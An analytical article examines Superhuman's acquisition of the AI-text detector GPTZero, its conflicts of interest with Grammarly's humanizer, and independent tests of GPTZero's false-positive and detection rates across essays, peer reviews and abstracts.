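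The detector labelled 14% of the articles AI and 86% human. In another Graphite test, it wrongly labelled 4.2% of human texts AI and missed 0.6% of AI texts. If those rates apply to search results, the same correction as before gives an AI share of about 10%, so the human share may be nearer 90%. The detector labelled only 7% of the articles ranked first AI.

Superhuman compares human writing to organic food and handmade goods, which became more valuable once factories made the alternatives cheap. Graphite's result is consistent with that, but it also weakens the case for a detector, because people who find their reading through Google already see little AI text without one. The need is greater for essays, job applications and emails, which Google doesn't rank and Graphite didn't sample. The comparison with organic food is also imperfect, because organic certification depends on inspecting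 farms. The equivalent for writing would be a record of how someone wrote the text, whereas a detector makes an estimate from the finished text.

A copy of GPTZero's public tracker from early June shows how GPTZero arrives at figures like the 16% that BetaKit saw. The company had scanned 2,978,668 texts and flagged 428,890 of them, or 14.4%. The share was 39.5% on LinkedIn, 22.3% on Medium, 16.8% on Substack, 9% on X and 4.8% on Reddit. The overall share therefore depends on how much text GPTZero scans from each site. A plain average of the five sites would be 18.5%, and scanning more Reddit posts would lower the overall share even if nobody's writing changed.

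Later that month, beSpacific's *The internet is filling up with AI* gave a figure of 34.3% for Medium. The change from the earlier figure is probably due to GPTZero scanning a different selection of posts, since Medium's writers are unlikely to have changed their habits so much in a few weeks.

The tracker also has a countdown to the day when the internet is "100% AI". In early June it stood at five and a half years, based on growth at X, LinkedIn and Reddit. Superhuman's press release presented this as a prediction that the internet will be entirely AI in "just five years", without mentioning that GPTZero, the company it was buying, runs the tracker. For Reddit to go from 4.8% to 100% in five and a half years, with no human-written posts left, its AI share would have to grow by about 74% every year.

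The forecast also conflicts with the study cited in the sentence before it. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and to 48% within two, then stayed near 50% for five quarters. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) focused mainly on this plateau. GPTZero reported the plateau on its blog, then wrote that it could "only assume" AI content would grow. The total may well grow. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of webpages with AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, nearly twice the earlier pace. Even at that rate, it would take more than nine years to rise from 24% to 100%, and if the AI share of new articles held at 50%, the growth would stop long before then.

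Employers and teachers may want to know who wrote a text regardless of whether AI writes 10% or 50% of the web, so Superhuman didn't need the forecast to justify buying GPTZero.

### One company on every side

Superhuman could now earn money from the same essay several times, because a student pays for a drafting tool and a humanizer, and the college pays for a detector to check the result. Every improvement in one product gives customers a reason to buy another. The Next Web described this as selling "the poison and the antidote", and Tech Brew's *The AI writing loop is eating itself* used the label "double agent". Gaviola (2026) pointed out in *Proving Humanity* that GPTZero's stated mission is to preserve what is human, while its new owner lets anyone humanize up to 1,500 AI-generated words for free.

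False positives can also be profitable. An honest student who fears being wrongly flagged has a reason to pay for a scan before handing in an essay, and then for a rewrite if the scan flags it. Selling rewrites could therefore help a detection company recover part of what it would lose when false positives drive customers away.

The more serious worry is that the detector could become more lenient toward text produced with Superhuman's own tools. The writing business brings in far more money than GPTZero does, and a customer who pays for Grammarly and then sees GPTZero flag the result will complain to the company that sells both. The detector's developers could introduce this bias without being ordered to, by responding to the complaints, adding more Grammarly-edited text labelled "human" to the training data, or working on rivals' humanizers first. Each decision could look like reasonable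 work on false positives.

Common ownership could also let the humanizer's developers run unlimited drafts through GPTZero and use the scores to adjust their tool until its output passes. GPTZero already trains its detector on humanized text, so the two teams could in principle train their tools against each other, and management would decide which tool to favor.

Customers would have trouble noticing if GPTZero became worse at detecting text from Superhuman's tools. Suppose it catches 70% of that text and 90% of other AI text, and Superhuman's tools produced 5% of the AI text in a test set. Overall recall would be 89%, a drop of one point that most people would put down to chance. GPTZero keeps its network's design and main settings secret, so outsiders couldn't find the cause by inspecting the network. GPTZero had a strong commercial reason to catch text from Grammarly's tools before the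 sale, which weakened that reason.

None of these critics offers evidence that GPTZero has favoured Superhuman's text. They argue from incentives, which is fair for a deal that had only just been announced, but incentives are only a reason to check for bias.

### The case for the deal

Superhuman's best reply is that it doesn't rely on detection alone. It says Authorship and Replay supplement the "verdict on the finished product" with a record of how the document was written. Authorship even marks passages that Grammarly's own AI rephrased, so it discloses the company's own output. But a writer can leave Authorship switched off, and Superhuman decides what the labels mean. Still, a teacher can watch a recording and judge it, but can't examine a detector's internal settings.

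Tech Brew, citing The New York Times, reports that Superhuman's head of education called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". Superhuman had just bought a detector, so the remark sounds like an admission that some of the critics' doubts are justified. It also fits a plan in which writers disclose how they used AI and show their records, so that nobody has to catch them. Disclosure works only if teachers and employers don't punish people for it, which Superhuman can't guarantee.

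Jenny Maxwell, general manager of Superhuman for Education, presents detection as a service to writers. Education Awards' *Superhuman to acquire GPTZero to build integrated AI detection and authorship platform* quotes her asking whether teachers can trust the work in front of them, and whether a student can trust that "their work demonstrates their original thinking". An honest student may well want to see a mistaken flag before the teacher does, while there is still time to save drafts or turn on a writing record. But a cheating student can use the same scan to find out which sentences still need rewording. The software can't tell the two apart, so it matters a lot what it suggests after a flag. A suggestion to keep a record mainly helps the honest student, while a one-click rewrite helps both and leaves the teacher with less evidence.

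The founders answer the charge of hypocrisy more directly by saying they never opposed AI writing. In *GPTZero founder*, Cui writes that AI is "neither good nor bad" and that its value depends on how people use it. He compares using it to taking an Uber, which is useful, though "you still want to know how to drive". Tian told Lichtenberg that detection was an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. In 2023 he was already urging schools to stop treating AI use as plagiarism, so the founders did not invent this view to suit a buyer.

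It is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because a company can believe both that AI writing is fine and that readers deserve to know when they are reading it. But sincere founders can still run a biased detector, particularly when someone else sets their budget.

Superhuman also has a commercial reason to keep the detector impartial. GPTZero is valuable to it only while teachers and publishers trust the results, and rivals such as Pangram would benefit from publishing a test that showed GPTZero failing to flag Grammarly's text, though this is a real threat only if someone runs the test.

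### What would reveal a bias

A useful test would start with a few thousand AI drafts. Researchers would reword some with Superhuman's tools and others, to a similar extent, with competitors' tools, then compare how many GPTZero catches in each group. With 1,000 texts per group and a recall of around 90%, a gap of less than about three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

One comparison wouldn't be enough, because Grammarly's humanizer may be better than its rivals. The researchers would also need results on the same texts from a version of GPTZero that predates the sale. If the old version caught 90% of the texts from Grammarly's humanizer and 90% of those from its rivals, and a new version caught 80% and 91%, the humanizer's quality could hardly explain the change, since the texts were the same. GPTZero updates its detector regularly, so someone has to collect the earlier results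 before the old version disappears.

Human writing needs a similar test. Researchers could take essays from before ChatGPT, correct the grammar of some with Grammarly and of others with a competing tool, and compare the false positive rates. A lower rate for Grammarly's essays could be a sign of favouritism or of better detection, since Superhuman has a lot of Grammarly-edited writing to train the detector on. The AI texts would help to separate the two explanations, because a detector that had become better at judging Grammarly-edited writing should catch more of the AI text among it, while one that had become more lenient would catch less.

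Changing GPTZero's labels could have the same effect as changing its network. If GPTZero stopped classifying human drafts polished with AI as a type of AI text, many students would be glad, and reasonably so if the AI had only fixed their spelling. The change would be suspicious if it applied to Grammarly's corrections but not to the same corrections from another tool.

Superhuman could settle much of this by publishing, for every new version of GPTZero, separate recall and false positive rates for text from Superhuman's own products, and by letting outsiders repeat the measurements. GPTZero has since offered researchers free access to its detector and a monthly $1,000 prize for findings made with it, which could pay for part of such a test. It also offers cash for human texts that the detector wrongly flags, but those rewards wouldn't uncover leniency towards Superhuman's tools, which would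 show up as AI text that passes as human.

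## August 2025 to December 2026: what independent tests found

Anyone checking GPTZero for favouritism after the sale needs to know how it performed before, and outside researchers had begun publishing test results ten months before the announcement. They found that GPTZero rarely mistook wholly human writing for AI and caught most unedited AI text. It did much worse on human writing that an AI had polished, which many of Grammarly's customers produce.

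### A cap on false accusations

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared GPTZero with two commercial rivals, Pangram and Originality, and with RoBERTa, an open-source detector. The University of Chicago researchers gathered 1,992 human passages from news stories, blogs, product reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

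They first set each detector's threshold to maximize recall minus the false positive rate, which treats a missed AI text and a false accusation as equally bad. Suppose one threshold gives a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, and a stricter one gives 90% and 0.5%. The looser threshold scores higher, 93 points to 89.5, though it produces four times as many false accusations.

For institutions that care more about false accusations, Jabarian and Imas proposed a "policy cap". A college picks the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, and sets each detector's threshold to stay within it, much as RAID does. It then compares how much AI text each detector catches. On 1,992 human passages, a cap of 0.5% allows at most nine false flags. The method also works when two companies' scores mean different things, as GPTZero's and Grammarly's do.

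Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap and still caught nearly all the AI text. GPTZero and Originality came next, and GPTZero was the better of the two at avoiding false positives. According to The Decoder, both kept their false positive rates at or below 1% on longer passages. RoBERTa was much worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that open-source detection misjudged up to 78% of human text.

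The passages ranged from about 1,000 words down to fewer than 50, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and Originality unsuitable for the shortest ones. Many of the social media posts that GPTZero's AI Vision labels are that short. GPTZero also cost the most of the three commercial detectors, almost three times as much as Pangram for each AI passage caught.

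### GPTZero's reply

GPTZero replied that the researchers had used the wrong number from its software's results. It said they had used the average of the AI probabilities for individual sentences, when they should have used the probability for the whole document.

The average of the sentence probabilities can differ a lot from the probability that AI wrote the whole essay. If each sentence in a ten-sentence essay is, taken alone, 60% likely to be AI, the average is 60%. But ten weak clues that point the same way add up to strong evidence. If the clues are independent, and human and AI essays are equally common, the odds that AI wrote the essay are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. GPTZero's network doesn't combine sentences this simply, but the example shows why an average can understate the evidence.

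GPTZero's objection is fair, but it may explain less than the company suggests. Jabarian and Imas fitted a threshold to each detector, so a score that always ran low would have received a low threshold. Using the sentence average by mistake would hurt GPTZero in that comparison only if the average was worse than the correct number at ranking AI texts above human ones. Rerunning the August 2025 detector with the correct number could settle that.

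GPTZero instead reran the test with a version dated 18 December 2025, so it changed the number and the detector at the same time.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 1 | 52 | 99.5% |
| Pangram | 1 | 85 | 99.1% |
| Originality | 2 | 1,369 | 85.0% |

GPTZero advertises this as 40% fewer missed texts than Pangram, a difference of 33 passages out of 7,968. The Pangram results may also be older than GPTZero's, since GPTZero describes Pangram's labels as the ones in use when the researchers collected their data. According to a note, GPTZero had results for only 6,879 passages for the Originality row, but the published percentages imply about 9,100.

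The single false positive is the more impressive figure because GPTZero counted "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" verdicts as flags, which can only increase false positives. GPTZero says it did not explicitly train on these passages, although it does train on the same kinds of writing.

### Peer reviews that an AI only polished

Some scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to correct their grammar and wording but not to write the review. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors can tell the difference. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce several kinds of AI-assisted review for the same papers. The harder part of the test used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models. GPTZero and Pangram 3.0, both in versions from early 2026,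 labelled these shares of the reviews "AI":

| How the review came about | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 1.0% | 0% |
| A person wrote it and an AI polished it | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| An AI expanded a person's main points | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| An AI wrote it from the paper and the official guidelines | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| An AI wrote it with extra reviewing advice | 95.8% | 99.3% |

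The researchers told the models that polished the reviews to preserve the meaning and technical content, discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter, and checked by hand that the reviews flagged as AI contained no new technical points. GPTZero labelled as AI 1.3% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 9.2% of those polished by Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba.

NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their text with AI, a 3% rate would have meant 2,250 false accusations.

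Saha and colleagues counted a "mixed" label as acceptable in these figures, but a stricter reader might not. GPTZero called only 10.5% of the polished reviews human and about 86% mixed, while Pangram called 74.7% human and about 22% mixed. A conference that bans all AI would therefore catch more polishing with GPTZero than with Pangram. But a teacher who uses GPTZero, allows grammar tools and treats "mixed" as suspicious would wrongly suspect nearly nine in ten students who used a chatbot to polish their writing.

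The 1% false positive rate on untouched reviews is higher than the near-zero rate in the company's own February 2026 test on peer reviews. The true rate could be even higher, because the untouched reviews had been public for years and GPTZero may have trained on them.

Saha and colleagues also put 100 human-written reviews through the proofreader in Grammarly, which Superhuman owns, and accepted every suggestion. Pangram labelled 89 of the edited reviews human, 11 mixed and none AI. The researchers didn't run the edited reviews through GPTZero, which Superhuman was about to buy.

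### What zero errors can prove

In May 2026, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram to find a detector for its study of the web pages that AI search engines cite. The test used 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark, divided equally among research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and 200 AI texts of the same kinds, written by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both detectors classified all 400 texts correctly.

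A perfect score on 200 human texts doesn't mean a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that a detector gets through n independent texts without a false flag is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. That gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This is known as the rule of three. For 200 texts it gives 1.5%. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human writing would still get a perfect score on about one such test in twenty.

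Larger tests allow a tighter limit. The research group Epoch AI tested GPTZero, Pangram and Originality on writing from before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the test used 495 passages by 99 authors of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. GPTZero and Pangram raised no false alarms, while Originality wrongly flagged 19 passages, or 3.8%. For GPTZero, the results with no errors, or just one, give these limits:

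| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | The true rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| GPTZero's rerun of the Chicago test | 1,992 | 1 | 0.24% |

With one error instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. Adding up the rows to get an even lower limit would be wrong, because the table leaves out the peer reviews, where GPTZero flagged 1%. The rule also assumes that the tested texts resemble the ones a user will check, so a test with no errors on Reddit posts is weak evidence about history essays.

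In the Grammarly test, Pangram labeled none of the 100 edited reviews as AI. By the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, about the same as the rate for reviews that a chatbot had polished.

Allaham and Diakopoulos then tested the detectors on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. After the researchers sorted the "mixed" verdicts into human or AI, GPTZero had classified 32 articles as human and Pangram 33. If AI wrote all 105, both detectors missed about 30%, although they had identified every AI text in the controlled test.

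The two detectors disagreed on 19 articles and both passed 23 as human. If their misses were independent, both would have passed only about 10. The correlation between their misses is 0.58, which weakens Superhuman's argument that two detectors are better than one. But nobody confirmed how the articles were written, and humans may have written some of the 23.

Another comparison from May 2026 put GPTZero further behind. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on essays, stories, news, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. For the commercial detectors, an AI score above 0.5 counted as flagging the text. Pangram was right 98.2% of the time, GPTZero 90.9% and Originality 89.7%.

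The AI texts came from eight small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which few students would choose for an essay. GPTZero's accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 97.0% depending on the model. It had a similar weakness in the first RAID results, where it caught almost everything from ChatGPT but only a quarter of the text from an obscure open model. GPTZero was right 99.4% of the time on college essays and 87.0% on fiction, but only 60% on scientific abstracts. Pangram and an open-source detector with otherwise quite different results also got 60% on the abstracts, so the problem may be in that part of the test. Anand and colleagues report that GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the AI texts, so most of its mistakes were probably missed AI texts rather than false accusations. It flagged only 2.9% of the text from the same models before they were trained as assistants.

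### Abstracts that an AI rewrote

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, from August 2026, tested GPTZero and Pangram 3.2 on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. It counted any score of 0.50 or more as a flag. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, GPTZero flagged 8.9% and Pangram 14.9%. Researchers could have used AI to write the later abstracts, so many of these flags may be correct.

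The rates varied by field. GPTZero flagged 1.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 15.2% of those in theology, which the study interprets as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. The older abstracts suggest otherwise, because GPTZero flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If it wrongly flagged 15% of theologians' prose, it should have flagged about 11 of them. Theologians may now use more AI than chemists do, or the older abstracts may have been in GPTZero's training data.

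The researchers also tested abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had either reworked or written new from the full article. GPTZero flagged 37.6% of the reworked older abstracts and 48.5% of the reworked recent ones, while Pangram flagged 64.4% and 80.1%. Of the new abstracts, GPTZero flagged about 85% and Pangram about 97%.

The study presents the reworked abstracts as a stand-in for permitted AI help, but they are an imperfect match. Gemini's instructions were to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. The result roughly reflects the risk for a student who asks a chatbot to "make this better", but it doesn't tell us much about someone who only accepts punctuation corrections.

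### Admissions essays and the "mixed" label

The strongest evidence on essays comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, published in September 2026. It covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, and they used version 3.9. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 had no ChatGPT, and those in 2022 had it for one day before the deadline, so almost any flag from those years is a false positive. The rates per essay were:

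| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pangram 3.1: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 3.1: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

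The rate here is less than 1%, as Superhuman advertises, if only "AI" verdicts count. Counting every "mixed" verdict as well raises it about tenfold, to more than 1%.

Because each applicant wrote several essays, the results also show whether false positives fall repeatedly on the same people. If errors were random at a rate of 1.4% per essay, 6.8% of applicants with five essays would get at least one flag. The actual share in 2020 was 6.4%. The expected shares for 2021 and 2022 were 4.9% and 7.7%, and the actual shares were 4.7% and 6.8%. Far fewer applicants would have been flagged if the detector had kept misjudging the same writers, so the errors cluster only slightly. An honest student with one "mixed" result is therefore unlikely to get many more, although the risk of at least one over a degree's worth of essays is considerable.

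The researchers removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting from the texts, then ran the detectors again. The label changed for 1,015 essays, 865 of which had first been labeled AI. Teachers who upload a whole file, with the assignment question at the top, may get a different result from those who paste in only the student's own words.

By 2025, GPTZero was labelling 29.4% of the essays as AI with high confidence. If its false positive rate was 0.3% or less, at most about 1 in 100 of those flags would be wrong. In a class where hardly anyone used AI, a far larger share of its flags would be wrong.

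### When a new language model arrives

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) examined what happens to a detector as AI companies release new models. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. In October 2026 they reported how Pangram 3.3.2 performed on the rewritten abstracts.

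Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. It missed many rewrites, even though Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only when it called a text fully human. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta.

To find out why, they trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's other rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier models from the same company still caught at least 85% of rewrites from 18 of the 20 newer models, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer. Those two models' vocabularies differed most from their predecessors'. A detector can therefore work well through several releases and then fail on the next, rather than declining steadily.

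A single detector trained on examples from all 23 models still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. If their errors had been independent, they would have flagged 20.6%. Superhuman plans to combine only two detectors, but the same trade-off applies if it flags a text whenever either one does.

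Nakajima and Mizuno didn't test GPTZero, and Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September, so neither the 0.02% nor the 79.8% measures GPTZero's rates. The same mechanism probably affects GPTZero, because it also learns from labelled examples, which can only come from models that already exist. How much of a new model's text GPTZero would miss depends on its training data and how quickly the company updates it. A new model doesn't change human writing, so the immediate danger is missed AI text rather than more false accusations. Recall figures can therefore become outdated when new models are released, and GPTZero's February figures come from tests on GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries.

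*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that general-purpose AI models now detect AI text as well as Pangram does. The researchers gave each model a document and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human documents in English, and Gemini flagged one. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram cost $376. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which if anything makes the result more credible, since it is awkward for the company. The study did not include GPTZero, but if GPTZero is no better than Pangram, Superhuman has bought a detector that customers may soon be able to replace with a chatbot.

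### Why the results differ

Much of the spread comes from the instructions given to the AI. GPTZero labelled 3.4% of the polished reviews AI but flagged 38% to 49% of the reworked abstracts. Both began as human text, but the AI was told to preserve the content of the reviews and to make changes to the abstracts. When Saha and colleagues loosened their instructions, the models began adding new points to the reviews, and Pangram labelled about 20% of the reviews AI.

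Which labels count as a flag often matters more than the exact threshold. In the August 2026 study, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent abstracts that GPTZero flagged only from 10.1% to 8.6%, presumably because few texts score between those values. In the admissions essays, counting "mixed" verdicts as flags raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

A longer text usually gives a detector more evidence. It also allows a safer rule, which is to check the text in short sections and act only if a large share of them look like AI. NeurIPS used Pangram this way in 2026 to screen position papers, and rejected 178 submissions. If each section of a ten-section paper has a 3% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance that six or more sections are wrongly flagged is about 1 in 7 million. Saha and colleagues caution that the errors may not be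 independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper.

Humanizers produced the widest disagreement:

| Text after a humanizer reworded it | GPTZero flagged | Pangram flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews written by AI | 86.7% | 44.6% |
| Peer reviews written by people and polished by AI | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| Abstracts written or reworked by AI | about 4% | 2% to 3% |

In this table, a review counts as detected only if it was labeled "AI". Pangram labeled another 48.2% of the AI-written reviews "mixed". Both studies used the same company's humanizer, though perhaps not the same version, yet GPTZero did well in one and failed almost completely in the other. Neither result matches the 93.5% that GPTZero measured in its own test, so any single figure for resistance to humanizers is likely to mislead.

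In the middle row, GPTZero labelled only 3.0% of the polished reviews as AI before they went through the humanizer. Honest writers who run their own lightly polished work through a humanizer to avoid a false flag could make one about twenty times more likely.

### Non-native and minority writers

The fear that detectors discriminate rests mostly on the 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by people taking an English test. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reported that OpenAI had held back a detection tool of its own, partly out of concern for groups such as students learning English.

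The newer evidence is much better for GPTZero. The admissions study found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had submitted scores from English tests such as TOEFL and IELTS. A gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed because GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT with high confidence, perhaps 30 people. These applicants also wrote carefully for a demanding programme, while the test-takers in 2023 wrote more simply. Nobody has shown that GPTZero now does equally well on beginners' English.

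The kind of human writing most at risk of being flagged as AI may also have changed. In 2023, detectors made this mistake with plain, predictable wording. In the August 2026 study, abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores from both GPTZero and Pangram. That pattern comes from human and AI texts combined, so it may only reflect Gemini's use of such words. But if it also holds for human writing alone, a student who has worked hard to sound academic could now be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one who writes simply.

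Non-native writers may still be flagged more often because of the tools they use. Saha and colleagues imitated reviewers who write in their own language by using ordinary translation software to translate English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results fully AI in every version of the experiment, compared with none of the originals. They didn't test GPTZero this way. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged essays from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones as AI-written. The programme had banned AI, so those flags point to real violations. In a course that allows translation and polishing, the same habits would expose international students to more false accusations, even if the detector flagged unaided writing at the same rate for everyone.

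There is less evidence about minority writers who grew up speaking English, because these tests compared people by nationality, English-test status or academic field, not by race or dialect. Equal treatment of international applicants doesn't guarantee equal treatment of, for example, speakers of African American English. The admissions office could check part of this, because its records include applicants' self-reported race and thousands of essays from before ChatGPT.

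## July to December 2026: what followed the agreement

Neither company appears to have published a notice that the sale closed. The best evidence is Fortune's October profile of the founders, in which Lichtenberg called Superhuman GPTZero's "new parent company" and wrote that Tian and Cui now led an authenticity team at Superhuman. Cui had also become a director of engineering there. Buyers don't normally give the other company's executives such jobs before a sale closes, so the sale probably closed between 23 June and 2 October.

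The other signs are weaker. AlleyWatch's *Superhuman Acquires Hoop, the AI Task Manager Built by Trello’s Early Executives* (2026) lists GPTZero among the companies Superhuman "recently acquired", but Engadget had used almost the same words on the day of the agreement. GPTZero's website now links to Superhuman and Grammarly under the heading "Company". On 2 December, however, GPTZero's announcement of the deal was still titled "GPTZero plans to join Superhuman", perhaps because nobody had updated it.

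### What became of the June promises

The main promise was to put GPTZero's tools in Superhuman Go. In August Superhuman was still promising this "soon", and it is unclear whether customers had them by December. Meanwhile, GPTZero has made its tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside software. GPTZero says this connection now covers both the text detector and the source checker. Customers can use them in any assistant that supports the standard, without waiting for Superhuman Go.

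GPTZero made AI Vision available in Gmail and Outlook, giving users part of the email detection they had asked for. Google and Microsoft run those services, so GPTZero could have done this without Superhuman. Pangram was advertising its own Gmail integration by September. It isn't clear whether GPTZero has yet reached the people who use Superhuman Mail and Grammarly for email.

GPTZero had also promised better links to learning and hiring software. In *GPTZero vs Pangram*, a post on the company's website, Napier lists connections to Canvas, Moodle and Google Classroom, which schools use to collect coursework, but doesn't say whether any of them changed after June. Progress on links to hiring software is also unclear.

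The company had promised teachers new material over the summer. Napier describes an AI grader that scores essays and checks them for AI-generated text at the same time. Napier gives no launch date, and the grader may be older than the deal.

Existing users can still subscribe to GPTZero separately or start for free. GPTZero promises not to keep documents that programmers send to its detector, and to store only "aggregate inputs" from people who use its website. That phrase is vague, and the vagueness matters more since the sale because Superhuman wants to combine its own data on how people write with GPTZero's detector. It is unclear whether prices or privacy terms have changed since June.

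### GPTZero's test of Grammarly's detector

GPTZero's own figures suggest that its detector and Grammarly's would often disagree. Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, compared version 4.3b with several competitors, including the detector that Grammarly sells:

| AI text | GPTZero caught | Grammarly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews and replies | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Essays | 100% | 89.0% |
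| Product reviews | 99.0% | 62.5% |
| Creative writing | 99.6% | 59.2% |
| 24 languages (GPTZero 3.7m) | 97.6% | 14.6% |
| Text altered to avoid detection | 91.8% | 11.2% |

Over the first four kinds of text, each detector had a false positive rate of 0.08%, but GPTZero caught 99.6% of the AI texts and Grammarly's detector caught 76.5%. Flagging a text when either detector flags it could therefore catch at most another 0.4% of the AI texts, and might double the false positive rate. Flagging a text only when both flag it would miss at least 23.5% of the AI texts. On these figures, Superhuman Go would do about as well with GPTZero alone as with both.

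GPTZero chose the texts and was advertising against Grammarly at the time, so the gap may be smaller in other tests. The result also doesn't contradict Grammarly's first place on RAID, because RAID ranks detectors at a looser threshold than Grammarly seems to use in its product, judging by Grammarly's false positive rate in this test.

### One false accusation in 50,000

GPTZero released version 5.0b on 4 November 2026. According to Napier, it is better at detecting AI-polished and AI-paraphrased text and produces fewer false positives. The company advertises a false positive rate "below 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts", which is 500 times lower than the 1% limit Superhuman gave in June.

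"Essay-length" means more than 300 words. GPTZero's *Make groundbreaking insights with AI detection* gives the headline figure for texts of that length and a false positive rate of about 1 in 4,000 for human texts of all lengths, so the rate for short texts must be higher still. If half the texts in the company's tests were short, the two figures imply a rate of about 1 in 2,100 for short texts. If only a fifth were short, it would be about 1 in 850. Most emails and social media posts are shorter than 300 words, so the headline figure doesn't apply to much of the writing that AI Vision labels.

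By the rule of three, GPTZero would have to classify about 150,000 human-written texts without error to support an error rate of 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence. In its largest published result of this kind, version 5.0 flagged none of 10,402 student essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of American school writing.

| Human texts, none flagged | Lowest rate the result can support |
|---|---|
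| 914 essays by English learners | about 1 in 300 |
| 1,172 essays by students with disabilities | about 1 in 390 |
| All 10,402 PERSUADE essays | about 1 in 3,500 |
| 150,000 texts (needed for the claim) | 1 in 50,000 |

The PERSUADE result is good, but a worse detector could have matched it. A detector with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, five times what GPTZero claims, would still have a 35% chance of making no errors on 10,402 essays. GPTZero may well have tested many more texts, but it repeats the 1 in 50,000 figure in several places without saying how many texts it is based on.

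GPTZero has also tested version 5.0 on collections of essays by people learning English, whose writing detectors often wrongly flagged as AI-generated in 2023. It reports a false positive rate of 0.00% on essays of 300 words or more, compared with 1.40% for Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to schools. These rates don't cover shorter essays, which beginners are more likely to write, so the risk to beginners is still uncertain.

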